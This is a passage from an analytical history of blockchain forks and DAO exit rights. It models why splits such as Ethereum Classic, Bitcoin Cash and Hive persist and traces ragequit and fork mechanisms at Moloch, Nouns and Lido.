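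On the new branch, about 75,000 ether of the rescued money was still uncollected in 2026. In January the people responsible for it announced that they would turn it into an endowment called TheDAO Security Fund, then worth more than $220 million (DL News). Jaupi's *Ethereum OGs Bring The DAO back in $220 Million Security Initiative* gives the amount moving into the fund as just over 70,500 ether, from contracts set up after the theft. Griff Green, a former Slock.it employee and one of the curators, told Unchained (2026) that nobody had touched the money since. The fund will earn income by staking part of the ether, which means putting it up as a validator's deposit, and will pay for work on Ethereum's security, mostly through DAO-style votes. Some of the ether stays available for members who still want to claim it. By mid-February a fall in the price of ether had cut the fund's value to about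 $150 million (CoinDesk).

The rule against editing the ledger survived on the old branch through four attacks in which an exception would have been easy to justify. It protected the attacker, and it protects anyone who fears that a community might one day vote to take their coins, but it did not help the exchanges that lost deposits in 2019 and 2020. Ethereum's users had much the same protection for at least five years after the fork without any written promise. Ethereum Classic adds a stated commitment never to make the first exception, but judging by its market value, very few people have been willing to pay for that.

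## Why some splits hold and most people stay, 2017 to 2026

Ethereum Classic has survived for ten years with few users. Many other attempts to split a blockchain have attracted almost nobody, even when plenty of people wanted the change. Whether a split holds depends on how strongly people feel about a rule, but also on what they expect others to do.

### One hundred users and two sets of rules

Suppose 100 users are on one chain. Each user scores 10 times the fraction of users on her chain, so she gets 10 points if everyone uses it and 5 if half do. She also gets a bonus, p, if her chain follows the rules she prefers. At first, 30 users want to change a rule and 70 want to keep it.

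If p = 5, a user who wants the new rule scores 10 points by staying on the old chain and 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 by leaving alone. She therefore stays, and so does every other dissenter who decides alone. Leaving alone would score higher only if p were above 9.9.

If all 30 leave on the same day and p = 5, each scores 3 + 5 = 8. Anyone who went back would join the other 70 and score 7.1 without the bonus, so nobody goes back. If p = 3, each of the 30 scores only 6 and would gain by returning. Each return shrinks the new chain and makes the next return more attractive, until nobody is left there. The split holds only if p is above 4.1.

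In general, k users on the smaller chain hold out if

10k/100 + p > 10(101 − k)/100, which simplifies to p > (101 − 2k)/10

| Users on the smaller chain | Score without the bonus | Score after switching alone | Bonus needed to stay there | Bonus needed to gain by leaving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| 30 | 3 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 7 |
| 50 | 5 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 5 |

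The last two columns differ because going back alone is worse than never having left. At p = 5, the split takes the 30 from 10 points each to 8, and the 70 from 15 each to 12. The 30 would have done better to stay, but none of them can recover the loss alone, so a split can last even if the people who made it regret it.

Now suppose that 85 users want the new rule and leave, which is roughly how Ethereum Classic started in 2016. The 15 who remain each score 1.5 + p, against 8.6 for following the majority, so they stay only if p, the value they place on the old rule, is above 7.1. If p is 5, each of the 85 gains 3.5 points by leaving, while each of the 15 drops from 15 points to 6.5 by staying or to 8.6 by following.

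### Coins on both chains

Anyone who held coins before a split owns the same number on both chains, so the choice between chains is much less stark than it has seemed so far. Suppose a coin's price also follows the share of users, and a coin sells for $10 when everyone uses its chain. After the 30 leave, an old-chain coin sells for $7 and a new-chain coin for $3. Mara had 10 coins worth $100 before the split, and she now has 10 on each chain, worth $100 in total. She can wait to see which chain does better, or sell her coins on the one she dislikes.

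She does lose money if value rises faster than size. If the price were $10 times the square of the share, her coins would sell for $4.90 each on one branch and $0.90 on the other, and her holding would be worth $58. *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019) allows for both cases by assuming that a coin's values on the two branches never add up to more than its value on an undivided chain. It cites an accident in March 2013 as evidence that splits destroy value. Two versions of Bitcoin's software disagreed about a block, the chain split for about eight hours, and Bitcoin's price fell from about $48 to $36. Nobody knew at the time which branch would survive, so the fall may reflect alarm as much as lasting loss.

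Because existing holders own both coins after a split, a new branch can attract users more easily. Abadi and Brunnermeier (2018), in *Blockchain Economics*, argue that competition between forks is much fiercer than ordinary competition between currencies, because users of the established coin receive an equal amount of the new one. Those users have something to gain by learning about the new coin, whereas the makers of a coin that starts with an empty ledger, such as Litecoin, first have to persuade people to buy in.

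This protection covers only coins from before the split. Wages, mining rewards and payments received afterwards exist on only one chain, so people who keep working there have more and more to lose if it fails.

### Why miners stick together, and why some don't

Biais and colleagues study that last effect among miners. Their title refers to a common belief that a single chain will always win as long as news travels instantly and nobody tries to cheat. They assume there are more than two miners, who care only about money and see every new block immediately. A miner earns the coin of the branch she works on. That coin is worth more if more miners work there, and nothing if fewer than two do. She cannot sell it until a random event forces her to stop mining.

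Under these assumptions, one equilibrium is for every miner to extend the longest chain, because anyone who mined a different branch alone would earn worthless coins. In other equilibria, each miner expects the rest to switch to a new branch after some arbitrary signal and so has to switch too. A shared expectation is therefore enough to start a fork.

The 2013 accident shows how expectations can settle a split. The newer software had the longer branch, but a large mining pool called BTC Guild could put the older version back in the majority on its own. After talking with developers, it switched to the older version and gave up the rewards it had earned on the newer branch. More than 24 blocks became void. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Biais and his co-authors, points out that this could have been self-interest as well as sacrifice. If BTC Guild expected the older branch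 to win anyway, it would lose the least money by switching immediately.

In *Blockchains, coordination and forks*, Biais, Bisière and colleagues apply the model to disputed upgrades among six miners. A mining reward is worth 1 on a chain with five or six miners, 3/4 with four, 1/2 with three, 1/4 with two, and nothing with one. Some miners have a private reason to want the upgrade, which multiplies the value of their rewards by 1 + b.

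Suppose two miners adopt the upgrade and four refuse. Each of the two earns rewards worth (1 + b)/4 and would earn 3/4 on the other chain. They stay if b is at least 2, meaning the upgrade at least triples the value of a reward to them. The other four stay where they are if their own b is no more than 2. No miner then gains by switching, so the split lasts.

In the 100-user example, the bonus is added to the score, so a sufficiently stubborn user will leave alone. In this model, the bonus multiplies a reward that is worth zero on an empty chain, so no miner leaves alone. However large the private benefits, there is one equilibrium in which everyone upgrades and another in which nobody does. Even six miners who all want the upgrade can stay on the old software. That assumption about rewards seems right for miners, who need somebody to buy their coins, but it fits people acting on principle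 less well. Faran and Granot trace the major splits to rival ideas of freedom, and someone may value a chain built on her idea of freedom even if its coin is nearly worthless.

The split can also last after the private benefit, b, disappears. Suppose b has fallen to zero and one of the two miners has earned 20 rewards on the small chain. The rewards are worth 5 as long as both miners stay. If he moves to the big chain and then has to sell his rewards, only one miner remains on the small chain and the 20 rewards are worth nothing. Biais and his co-authors call this a vested interest, and it grows with every block he mines.

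The mechanism requires miners large enough for one departure to matter. This condition was realistic for Bitcoin, where ten pools had about 86% of the computing capacity in May 2018. The mechanism explains less about Ethereum Classic, whose miners moved freely to whichever branch paid better. The basic model holds difficulty constant, so it omits the incentive to return to a chain whose mining puzzle has become easier.

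### Users, exchanges and equipment makers

Abadi and Brunnermeier start from the users instead. In their main model, each user chooses between two ledgers and wants to be where others are. She also has a personal stake in the records, such as a balance or a credit score. Someone proposes the rules and fees for each ledger. Because users are slightly unsure which ledger is better, the model has only one predicted outcome.

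They conclude that a public blockchain's record-keepers can't charge much more than their costs. Anyone can copy the ledger and anyone can become a record-keeper, so users may fork the ledger if fees are high. A traditional operator such as a bank has more protection, because customers who leave cannot take everybody's records with them.

The result weakens on a permissioned blockchain, where only an approved group may add records. The group's members profit from their position and can collude to stop a rival fork from surviving, because no outsider can step in and run it. Being able to copy the ledger therefore does little for dissenters.

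*The Political Economy of Blockchain Governance* (Lee, Moroz and Parkes, 2020) adds the role of exchanges. In its model, one person proposes a new rule and everyone else decides whether to adopt it. Users care about how close the rule is to their ideal and how many others share their chain. A chain also needs a minimum number of users, because exchanges won't list a coin that hardly anyone uses. Both chains survive if each has enough users. If only one does, everyone ends up on it, even those who preferred the other rule.

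Suppose exchanges refuse any coin with fewer than 20 of the 100 users. The 15 who stayed behind now have to follow the 85, even at p = 9, where they would otherwise have stayed. Lee and his co-authors describe this as a majority coercing a minority. They add that a proposer may water down a plan to win enough support to push the old chain below the threshold. They also say that someone who controls the old chain can make it less attractive in advance, and give Ethereum's difficulty bomb as an example.

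In practice, exchanges use their own judgement. Poloniex's early listing of Ethereum Classic helped create the support that is a precondition in the model.

The model also suggests that a bold proposal can attract more support than a cautious one. Suppose the old rule is at 0 on a scale and an enthusiast's ideal is at 5. She loses the square of the distance between her chain's rule and her ideal, and gains up to 9 points from the size of its network. On the old chain with everyone else, she scores −25 + 9 = −16. An empty chain with its rule at 0.5 would give her −20.25, so she stays. An empty chain with its rule at 2 would give her −9, so she leaves, and others can then join her. The formal model excludes proposals this close to the old rule to guarantee a single outcome, so the example works better as an intuition than as a proven result.

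In *Corporate Capture of Blockchain Governance*, Ferreira, Li and Nikolowa (2019) examine who controls miners' support for a version of the rules. Whoever runs a mining pool decides which version the pool's computing power supports. Their model includes equipment makers, pools and many small miners, all acting for profit. Equipment makers care which rules win because chips are designed for a particular set of rules.

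A company that sells chips and runs mining pools can charge low pool fees because cheap pools help it sell more chips. The low fees attract miners, whose votes the company can use to support rules that make its chips cheaper to produce, even if those rules reduce the coin's price. Ferreira and his co-authors find that such a company always captures the vote if the coin's initial price is high enough. A small miner who objects could leave the pool, but would give up better terms and hardly change the result, so each miner stays and relies on others to protest. Users can also leave, which lowers the coin's price, but in the model this doesn't prevent capture.

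### Bitcoin Cash and the fork that never happened

The main example in that paper is Bitmain, a Chinese company that had about 74.5% of the market for specialised mining equipment, according to its 2018 prospectus. Pools linked to it supplied around 30% or more of Bitcoin's computing power from October 2016 to early 2021. Bitmain was a prominent backer of Bitcoin Cash, the largest split in Bitcoin's history.

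The dispute was about Bitcoin's limit of 1 megabyte per block, in place since 2010. As Bitcoin grew, blocks filled up and users wanted more room. In May 2017 most mining pool operators signed a compromise known as the New York Agreement. Under its plan, called SegWit2x, Bitcoin would first adopt SegWit, a soft fork that changed how blocks store signatures, and then double the limit to 2 megabytes through a hard fork in November.

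On 1 August 2017, supporters of larger blocks launched Bitcoin Cash, which copied Bitcoin's ledger and raised the block size limit to 8 megabytes. Some had a financial motive. According to Biais and colleagues, Bitmain owned a patent on a faster mining technique that SegWit restricted but Bitcoin Cash allowed. Their six-miner example includes this kind of private benefit, and Bitmain was large enough to act on it.

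Lee and his co-authors note that people tried to raise the limit to 2, 4 and even 7 megabytes between 2010 and 2017, but only the jump to 8 produced a successful fork. They suggest that its boldness may have attracted support. But Bitcoin was busier by 2017, and Bitcoin Cash had a powerful sponsor, so the size of the jump may have mattered little.

In early November 2017, miners were making about 10 billion billion guesses a second on Bitcoin and fewer than 2 billion billion on Bitcoin Cash. The backers of SegWit2x then abandoned their hard fork, although many observers had predicted another split. Many miners responded by moving to Bitcoin Cash, and on 12 November the two chains briefly had about the same mining power. Some miners may have been following profits, since the same machines worked on both chains. Fidelity Digital Assets' *Hard vs Soft Forks* reports that most developers, users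 and institutional money stayed with Bitcoin.

SegWit2x is the more surprising failure because it began with a signed agreement among most of the pools. The agreement showed that they liked the plan, but it did not make each pool confident that the others, or the users, would still follow it in November. Six miners who all want an upgrade can fail to adopt it for the same reason.

Bitcoin Cash itself split in November 2018, although it had scheduled regular hard forks to make upgrades routine, so that nobody would need to leave over one. The faction that left founded Bitcoin SV, which raised the block limit from 32 megabytes to 128. Like the founders of William Lane's second colony in Paraguay, its members had already left once before. Ferreira and his co-authors report that the prices of both coins fell steeply right after the split.

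These episodes support only part of the capture theory. Bitmain used its computing power to help a new chain survive, but it did not get its way on Bitcoin itself.

### Hive leaves some balances behind

The models assume that a fork copies everybody's coins, but the founders of Hive chose not to do this when they split from Steem, a blockchain that ran a social network and paid people for popular posts. Steem's coin holders elected 20 main block producers, called witnesses, with votes in proportion to their coins. Steemit Inc., the company behind the network, had acquired roughly a fifth of all coins at the start, and many users understood that it would not use them to vote.

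In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, bought the company. The witnesses feared that he would use its coins to take control, so they adopted a soft fork that froze the coins. On 2 March Sun replaced the main witnesses with his own candidates. Several large exchanges helped him by voting with their customers' coins. The new witnesses lifted the freeze.

The old witnesses and their supporters had lost the vote and were unlikely to win another, so they left. On 20 March they launched Hive with a copy of Steem's code, posts and balances. They left out the coins held by Steemit Inc. and by certain accounts that had supported Sun's witnesses, though those holders kept their coins on Steem.

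These exclusions removed the voting bloc that had driven the founders out. An exact copy would have given Sun the same power on the new chain. But leaving out people for how they voted is harder to defend than leaving out the company, and it means holders cannot count on owning coins on both chains after a split. Mara's $100 would have become $70 if the founders had disliked her vote.

Witnesses on Steem, the original chain, did something similar in May 2020. They adopted a hard fork that took about 23.6 million coins, then worth roughly $5 million, from 64 accounts, many of them linked to Hive. People who joHive therefore risked losing the coins they still held on Steem. Neither group could stop the other from editing its ledger, because each had given up or lost its vote on the other chain.

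### Dollars that stay on one chain

In September 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with validators in an upgrade called the Merge. Some miners kept a copy of the old system running and named it EthereumPoW, after proof of work, the mining method Ethereum had dropped. One of its leading promoters was Chandler Guo, who had threatened to attack Ethereum Classic in 2016. The miners had expensive machines and clearly stood to benefit personally. They also had the complete ledger, and several exchanges listed their coin, but within weeks it was selling for about 1% of ether's price or less.

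By then Ethereum's ledger recorded claims on many outside assets, and a fork could copy the records but not the assets. Many of its applications relied on stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for dollars. Circle and Tether, the largest issuers, announced in August 2022 that they would support only the branch with validators. Abadi and Brunnermeier describe the difficulty as a gap between ownership and possession. A blockchain can transfer the deed to a house, but somebody still has to make sure that the buyer can move in.

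A worthless stablecoin also damages contracts that depend on it. Suppose a lending contract holds 10 coins as security for a loan of 50 dollar tokens. On the branch that the issuer rejects, those tokens sell for almost nothing. The borrower buys 50 of them, repays the loan and takes back his 10 coins, leaving the lender with the tokens. People expect this, so they withdraw whatever they can before the split.

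In the 100-user example, suppose the lack of working dollar tokens lowers the score of everyone on the smaller chain by 3 points. At p = 5, the 30 users who left now score 5 each instead of 8. Each could get 7.1 by returning, so they gradually return. The bonus they need to stay on the smaller chain rises from 4.1 to 7.1, although nobody has changed their mind about the rules.

Whether the stablecoin issuers decided the outcome in 2022 is less clear. Ethereum's developers and nearly all of its applications were also moving to the proof-of-stake chain, and EthereumPoW would probably have stayed small even if the issuers had redeemed its stablecoins for dollars. In an evenly divided community, an announcement like theirs could decide which chain prevails, because everyone would know in advance which chain's stablecoins would be redeemable. The issuers would not need anyone's vote to make it.

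### One theft left alone and one reversed

On 21 February 2025 attackers stole about 400,000 ether, worth around $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. They had tricked its staff into signing a transaction that gave away control of a wallet. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation blamed North Korea. A few prominent industry figures asked whether Ethereum should reverse the theft, as it had done for The DAO, but the developers rejected the idea and no serious proposal followed.

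The Bybit theft was more than 25 times as large as the DAO theft in dollars, but much smaller as a share of all ether (about a third of 1%), which meant that far fewer Ethereum users had lost money. Bybit also covered the loss itself.

Timing mattered at least as much. The DAO's rules had trapped the stolen ether for weeks, so the developers could move it without touching anyone else's money. Bybit's attackers could immediately spend the ether they stole, and soon began exchanging it for other currencies. Taking it back would have meant taking it from whoever had received it, or cancelling everybody's later transactions. Abadi and Brunnermeier count it as a strength of blockchains that a community can roll back history by ignoring everything recorded after an attack, but the Bybit theft shows how quickly that becomes impractical on a busy network.

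Three months later, validators on another blockchain, Sui, did intervene. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took roughly $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Within hours the validators stopped processing transactions from the attacker's accounts, which froze about $160 million. The attacker had already moved the rest to Ethereum. Validators with about 90% of the staked coins then voted for an upgrade that moved the frozen money without the attacker's signature, so that Cetus could repay its users.

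The freeze avoided the flaw that had defeated Ethereum's attempted freeze in 2016, because validators could reject a transaction after checking whose account had sent it, without running its code first. Sui's small number of validators, a little over 100, also helped them agree on a response in hours. No lasting split followed. Anyone who thought the attacker should keep the money could copy the software, but would have needed validators, exchanges and stablecoin issuers to join them. Abadi and Brunnermeier's warning about closed groups of record-keepers partly applies here, even though Sui is formally open to new validators. A small group that can rescue victims quickly could also freeze the funds of an unpopular user who had stolen nothing.

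### Whether hard forks have declined

Early writers often presented forking as an easy remedy. *Blockchain Governance* called a hard fork undesirable but "relatively cost-effective" compared with splitting a government. The 2026 paper *Disruptive Secession Displaced* argues that forking has become less of an option as networks have matured. Its evidence is a chronology of forks at the largest networks and family trees showing which projects copied whose code.

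According to the paper, a network becomes harder to leave as people build on it. Exchanges and wallet makers commit to one chain, businesses invest in tools that only work there, and stablecoins accumulate. These investments depend on the network's rules staying predictable, and once made, they give more people a reason to keep the network together. How hard it is to leave therefore depends partly on how the network is governed and is not fixed by the technology.

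People who want different rules can also get them without splitting a community. They can copy the code and start an empty ledger, or build a smaller network on top of a larger one, with its own rules for everyday transactions. Some formerly independent blockchains have moved onto a larger one in this way. A network can also make its own rules easier to change. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* gives the example of Tezos, whose software can replace its own rules after a vote, without a hard fork.

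The cases in this history fit the finding. Bitcoin alone had two notable splits in 2017 and about a dozen smaller ones that December, including Bitcoin God and Super Bitcoin. Hive followed in 2020 and EthereumPoW in 2022, while the Bybit theft led to no proposal with serious support. But a few well-known cases are a weak test, and a count of forks can mislead for several reasons.

Routine upgrades are often hard forks too. Ethereum still has them regularly, and almost everyone installs the new software. A useful count of forks therefore has to separate upgrades from disputes, and lasting splits from announcements that attracted nobody. 2017 was also an unusual starting point, because a fork could be a quick way to make money when prices were rising. Biais et al. report that the developers of Bitcoin Gold created 100,000 coins before opening their chain to other miners, and hid a 0.5% fee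 in the mining software they supplied. Lee et al. suggest that some people proposed forks they knew would fail, to draw attention away from rival proposals. If many of the early forks were schemes or distractions, we can learn little about serious dissent from their disappearance.

A chronology of today's largest networks may also miss splits in smaller communities, because the largest networks are those that held together well enough to grow. Ethereum Classic's current argument over its treasury, for example, could still end in a split.

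### Dissent without departure

Karen Yeung and David Galindo Chacon (2019) object to relying on forks at all in *Why do public blockchains need formal and effective internal governance mechanisms?* They start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that a modern legal system needs not only rules of conduct but also a way to identify which rules are valid, a way to change them, and an official body to settle disputes. A public blockchain has rules of conduct in its code but none of the other three.

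Yeung and Galindo point out that following the longest chain is only a habit that is usually profitable for miners, not a way to identify the valid ledger. Miners can ignore it, and some did in 2016. A fork then leaves two ledgers without settling which is right. A speculator with coins on both may tolerate this, but someone whose house or pension depends on the record could be worse off than if their side had lost the dispute. Yeung and Galindo expected public blockchains to remain marginal unless they developed formal institutions, and thought private ones were more likely to spread.

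That forecast looks too strong now that companies keep billions of dollars on public blockchains, though the objection itself holds up better. Stablecoin issuers have partly filled the gap, because users can tell which branch counts by which one an issuer honours. But issuers answer to their owners and regulators rather than to the users whose dispute they settle.

Defenders of forking reply that the option to fork can have an effect even when nobody uses it, as it does in open-source projects. Pearson (2017), in *You Want Democracy?*, argues that this option empowers cryptocurrency users who stay as well as those who leave. Competition from other networks can have a similar effect. *Blockchain networks as constitutional and competitive polycentric orders* treats pressure from rival networks as one source of rule changes at Bitcoin and Ethereum, and *Constitutions and Blockchains* describes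 blockchains as competing on exit costs. A user who finds it too hard to split Ethereum can still sell her ether and move to another network.

The 100-user example shows when a threat to fork should work. At p = 5, each of the 70 would lose three points if the 30 left, so the 70 have reason to accept a compromise in which they lose less. The 30 would also lose two points each, much as strikers lose wages, but the 70 know that a split would last. If the new chain has no working dollar tokens, the 70 know that the 30 would soon return, and they can ignore the threat.

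Hard forks could become rarer because majorities concede before minorities leave, or because minorities no longer have anywhere useful to go. Counting forks cannot show which explanation is right. That would require evidence of what majorities conceded while minorities were still threatening to leave, and Bitcoin's experience in 2017 gives little support to the first explanation. The strongest supporters of larger blocks left in August, and when SegWit2x's modest block size increase came up for adoption in November, many of the people most likely to fight for it were already on another chain.

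## Exit rights written into the rules, 2019 to 2026

People who split a blockchain keep their coins, but they get no share of a common fund unless its rules provide for one. The DAO's rules provided for a share, but its split procedure was slow and flawed. Later organisations tried to make it simple enough for members who disliked a rule to leave without breaking the institution.

### Moloch DAO's ragequit

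Moloch DAO, launched in 2019, pools ether to pay for software that many Ethereum projects need but none wants to finance alone. Its members hold shares, which carry votes and a claim on the treasury. Ragequit is a member's right to destroy some or all of her shares and take out the matching part of the treasury:

ether received = shares destroyed ÷ all shares × ether in the treasury

A member who leaves needs nobody's approval, and the contract pays her immediately. Members vote on each proposal for 7 days, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides it, with no quorum. A proposal that passes takes effect after a 7-day grace period, so anyone who voted no or did not vote can leave first. Mark and colleagues had recommended this kind of delay for The DAO.

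Suppose there are 100 shares and 1,000 ether, and Mara owns 10 shares. A proposal would pay a contractor with 25 new shares, which he could exchange for ether by ragequitting. Mara votes no, but the proposal passes.

| | Mara stays | Mara leaves in the grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Ether that Mara's shares are worth, or that she takes | 80 | 100 |
| Ether that the contractor's shares are worth | 200 | 196 |
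| Ether per share for everyone else | 8 | 7.83 |

A member who leaves avoids the payment entirely, and the members who stay pay a little more. Moloch's documentation presents this as a reason not to vote for anything that will drive others out, although members who voted no and stayed also pay the extra amount.

The grace period also protects members from a hostile majority. Holders of 51 shares could vote themselves a million new ones, but the owners of the other 49 could leave with 490 ether before the new shares existed. This protects only members who notice within the week.

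Members who vote yes must stay until the contract has processed the proposal, so they cannot approve a grant and then avoid paying for it. To limit what they might owe, the contract rejects the proposal if the number of shares has fallen below a third of the highest number recorded when any member voted yes. In Mara's fund, that would happen if fewer than 34 shares remained.

The lock on yes voters keeps a member from leaving until the contract has processed the latest proposal she supported. The contract processes proposals in order, so if a hostile proposal is seventh in the queue and Mara votes yes to a harmless eighth, she cannot leave until after the hostile one takes effect. The DAO had a similar lock, but it also applied to members who voted no.

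Members cannot sell their shares, and an applicant needs a sponsor and a majority vote to join. An outsider who only wants part of the treasury therefore has to persuade the members to let him in.

### The fork that Nouns DAO designed

From 2021, Nouns DAO sold membership by auctioning one Noun a day. A Noun is a pixel-art character recorded on Ethereum as a non-fungible token (NFT), meaning a unique token. Each Noun carried one vote, and the winning bid went into a common treasury. Eschenbaum and Greber (2025), in *Repeated Auctions with Speculators*, put the treasury at about $55 million in May 2023. The members had paid for, among other things, a Super Bowl commercial with Bud Light and the naming of a rare frog species in Ecuador.

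Nouns members rejected a ragequit proposal in March 2023, according to Tally's *NounsDAO*, a newsletter about DAO governance. In May, David Brai and Elad Mallel, who write smart contracts for Nouns under the name verbs, offered a four-step alternative. *Introducing Nouns Fork* (Brai and Mallel, 2023) explains that they wanted departures to be rare and to involve large groups, to prevent financial abuse.

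1. A holder who wants to leave puts her Nouns in escrow, where a contract holds them. She can take them back until the fork starts, but she cannot vote with them.
2. Once the escrow holds 20% of all Nouns, someone triggers the fork, which creates a new DAO.
3. Other holders have about seven days to join. The old DAO cannot carry out any proposals in that time.
4. The new DAO receives a proportional share of the old one's ether and other currency tokens. Each leaver swaps her Nouns for new ones with the same numbers and artwork.

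The old DAO kept any NFTs in its treasury because the designers had not yet settled on a fair way to divide them. Unlike The DAO's child DAOs, the new DAO could change its own code by vote.

Brai and Mallel knew that an attacker could follow a minority into its new DAO, as critics had warned about The DAO in 2016. They therefore gave every new DAO ordinary ragequit, which let each member withdraw individually. This also made forking more attractive to people interested only in the money, who needed others to join them in leaving the old DAO but could then cash out of the new one on their own.

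An earlier draft, *DAO Split design (prev. known as Ragequit Threshold)*, would have let only the losing side in a vote leave. Brai and Mallel dropped this restriction because owners could delegate their votes, and the contract did not record which Nouns a delegate had used. The final version let owners leave for any reason, including profit. Charlie Feng argued at the time that a dishonest minority could exploit the fork to drain the treasury repeatedly.

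### Half of Nouns leaves

In mid-August 2023 the cheapest Nouns sold for less than 30 ether, while each Noun's share of the treasury, its book value, was about 36 ether. Anyone who bought at 30 and redeemed at 35.5 a month later would make 18%.

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Nouns DAO fractures in 27 million split* reports that some traders had been buying Nouns for months in the hope of cashing out. On 8 September a trader called DCFGod, who owned 28 Nouns, announced that holders had passed the 20% threshold. CoinDesk (2023) wrote that traders looking for easy money had pushed the price of Nouns close to book value for the first time since December.

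When the joining period ended on 15 September, 472 Nouns had left, more than half of the total. They took about 16,750 ether, worth more than $27 million. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days* reports that members of the new DAO then ragequit at 35.5 ether per Noun, reducing its treasury to 7,700 ether within three days. By October less than 1,000 ether was left, according to Blockworks. Some leavers had insisted that theirs was the genuine Nouns DAO, but *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs* (2026) concludes that the new DAO never rebuilt a working community.

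The buying beforehand and the gap between price and book value show that speculators took part. They probably helped to reach the threshold, but this evidence doesn't show how many of the 472 Nouns were theirs. Nor do the withdrawals prove that most leavers were speculators, because a long-standing member who had lost faith in the project would also have taken the money. Some leavers did complain about poor decisions and a lack of leadership. Nouns had sold for over 100 ether in mid-2022, so anyone who bought then and left with 35.5 ether lost heavily.

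### Where the profit comes from

A proportional exit doesn't by itself make the remaining members poorer. If a treasury holds 3,600 ether for 100 Nouns and the holders of 50 Nouns leave with 1,800 ether, the treasury still has 36 ether for each remaining Noun. The remaining members do have less to spend together, which matters for anything with a fixed price, such as a television commercial.

Members lose money when the DAO sells new memberships for less than book value. Suppose a speculator wins the next auction at 25 ether. The DAO now has 101 Nouns and 3,625 ether, or 35.89 ether per Noun. She makes 10.89 ether when she redeems, and the 100 older Nouns have each lost 0.11 ether. If she had instead bought from an existing member for 30 ether, her profit would have come from the seller, who could have waited and redeemed the Noun himself.

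Eschenbaum and Greber model this as a series of auctions. Ordinary bidders want a Noun for its own sake, while speculators want only the payout and cannot collect it until they own enough Nouns to force a fork. One simulation starts with 10 Nouns and a treasury of 10, and no ordinary bidder values a Noun at more than 1. The model predicts a fork after 2 auctions if the threshold is 10%, after 3 at 20%, after 8 at 30%, and no fork at 40% or more. With a threshold of 10%, speculators can expect to force a fork even if the treasury starts empty, because ordinary bidders' payments fund the payout.

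The remedy that works best in the model caps each payout at the price the DAO received for that Noun. *Heal Noun O'Clock* (2024), a report on the same research for Nouns members, gives the example of Alice, who paid 40 of the 100 ether that the DAO has raised at auction. If the treasury now holds 90 ether, she can leave with 36. If other income has brought it to 120, she gets 40, not 48. Under this cap, nobody can profit by joining just to leave, but the report calls the scheme challenging to implement.

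The alternatives also hurt honest leavers. A payout tax takes money from them too, and a delay exposes them to changes in the price of ether. The DAO could also commit to spending its treasury quickly enough that speculators lose interest, but it would have to keep that commitment.

Eschenbaum and Greber assume that only speculators want to leave, so their model can estimate the cost of an exit right but not its value to a minority facing a hostile majority.

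### Nouns changes its rules

A week after the first fork, a member of Nouns DAO proposed *Lower fork threshold to 10%* (2023), which halved the share of votes needed to fork and cut the joining period to 3.5 days. The DAO adopted it. The member accepted that the gap between price and book value would remain until members spent more of the treasury. Until then, the member argued, speculators who needed 20% of the votes to leave would build up a large bloc and use it to vote against spending. A lower threshold would let them leave in smaller groups, and competition among them would reduce their profits.

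The simulation suggests that lower thresholds bring forks sooner. But it has only one speculator bidding in each auction, so it leaves out the competition that the proposal relied on.

Nouns DAO forked a second time in October 2023, after somebody proposed forcing it to keep spending. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO is forking again* counted 62 Nouns and about 2,035 ether in the fork shortly before it closed. By July 2024 the DAO had forked three times, and its treasury was at 40% of its $50 million peak.

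Nouns then had another reason to drop the fork, because the DAO planned to become a decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) under Wyoming law, which restricts payments to members. In September 2024, *From Forks to Streams* (verbs, 2024) suggested refunding part of a buyer's own payment instead. A month later, *Updated spec for stream based minority protection* (verbs, 2024) revised the terms. In its example, Alice wins an auction at 10 ether. The DAO receives 2 at once, and the other 8 go into a separate contract that passes them to the DAO over 1,500 days. If she returns her Noun after 375 days, she gets back the 6 ether that the DAO has not yet received.

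A buyer can never take out more than she put in, so the plan removes the speculator's profit. But holders of older Nouns would get no refund, and the plan was to disable the fork by raising its threshold to 100%, so they would have to find someone to buy their Nouns if they wanted to leave. Nouns DAO's *Nouns DUNA Bylaws and Formation* also forbids paying surplus assets to members if the association closes down, and sends the money to a charitable cause instead.

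In April 2026, Peaster's *Nouns Is Dead, Long Live Nouns* reported that a few large holders had acquired enough Nouns to pass proposals alone. Peaster, who admires the original project, considers this a capture. The group set a minimum bid of 2.8 ether, which it called a Noun's book value. This minimum prevents the loss in the auction example, because no newcomer can pay less than her share of the treasury, but it also stopped the auctions. By mid-May the DAO had gone more than two weeks without a sale, according to *Resume the Proliferation* (Nouns DAO, 2026), a proposal to remove the minimum. That proposal failed for lack of a quorum, as did *Make Nouns Bid Again!* (Nouns DAO, 2026) two weeks later.

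Peaster says some long-standing members are working on a new version of Nouns. They can copy the artwork, which the founders released for anyone to use, but they would have to raise their own money.

### Lido and the stakers who cannot vote

Lido stakes people's ether for them and gives them a token called stETH, which represents their deposit. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to the software. A bad change could cost the stakers their ether, yet they have no vote on it. A post on Lido's forum, *LDO+stETH dual governance*, describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which one group makes decisions with another group's money.

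In a vote that ended on 30 June 2025, holders of Lido's LDO token agreed to limit their own power. Under dual governance, stakers can delay a decision by locking stETH in an escrow contract. Lido's *Dual Governance* lists the thresholds, and its user guide gives the normal delay.

| Share of all stETH in escrow | What happens to decisions that LDO holders have approved |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | They take effect after 3 days |
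| From 1% to 10% | They wait between 5 and 45 days, longer as the share rises |
| 10% or more | None can take effect until everyone in the escrow has withdrawn |

Stakers could already withdraw their ether before dual governance, but a fixed notice period might run out while they were still waiting to leave. Ethereum makes all departing validators leave through a single queue, so a mass withdrawal can take weeks or months. Under dual governance, above the 10% threshold, the notice period lasts until the withdrawals are complete.

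LDO holders can cancel the proposal while stakers are still signalling, and stakers can then unlock their tokens and stay. Once the escrow reaches 10%, everyone with stETH in it has to leave. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* explains that stakers who had already requested a withdrawal and locked that claim in the escrow must wait a further 60 to 180 days for their money. These consequences discourage stakers from blocking a change out of spite, although a large staker could still lock up a few per cent and cause weeks of delay without leaving.

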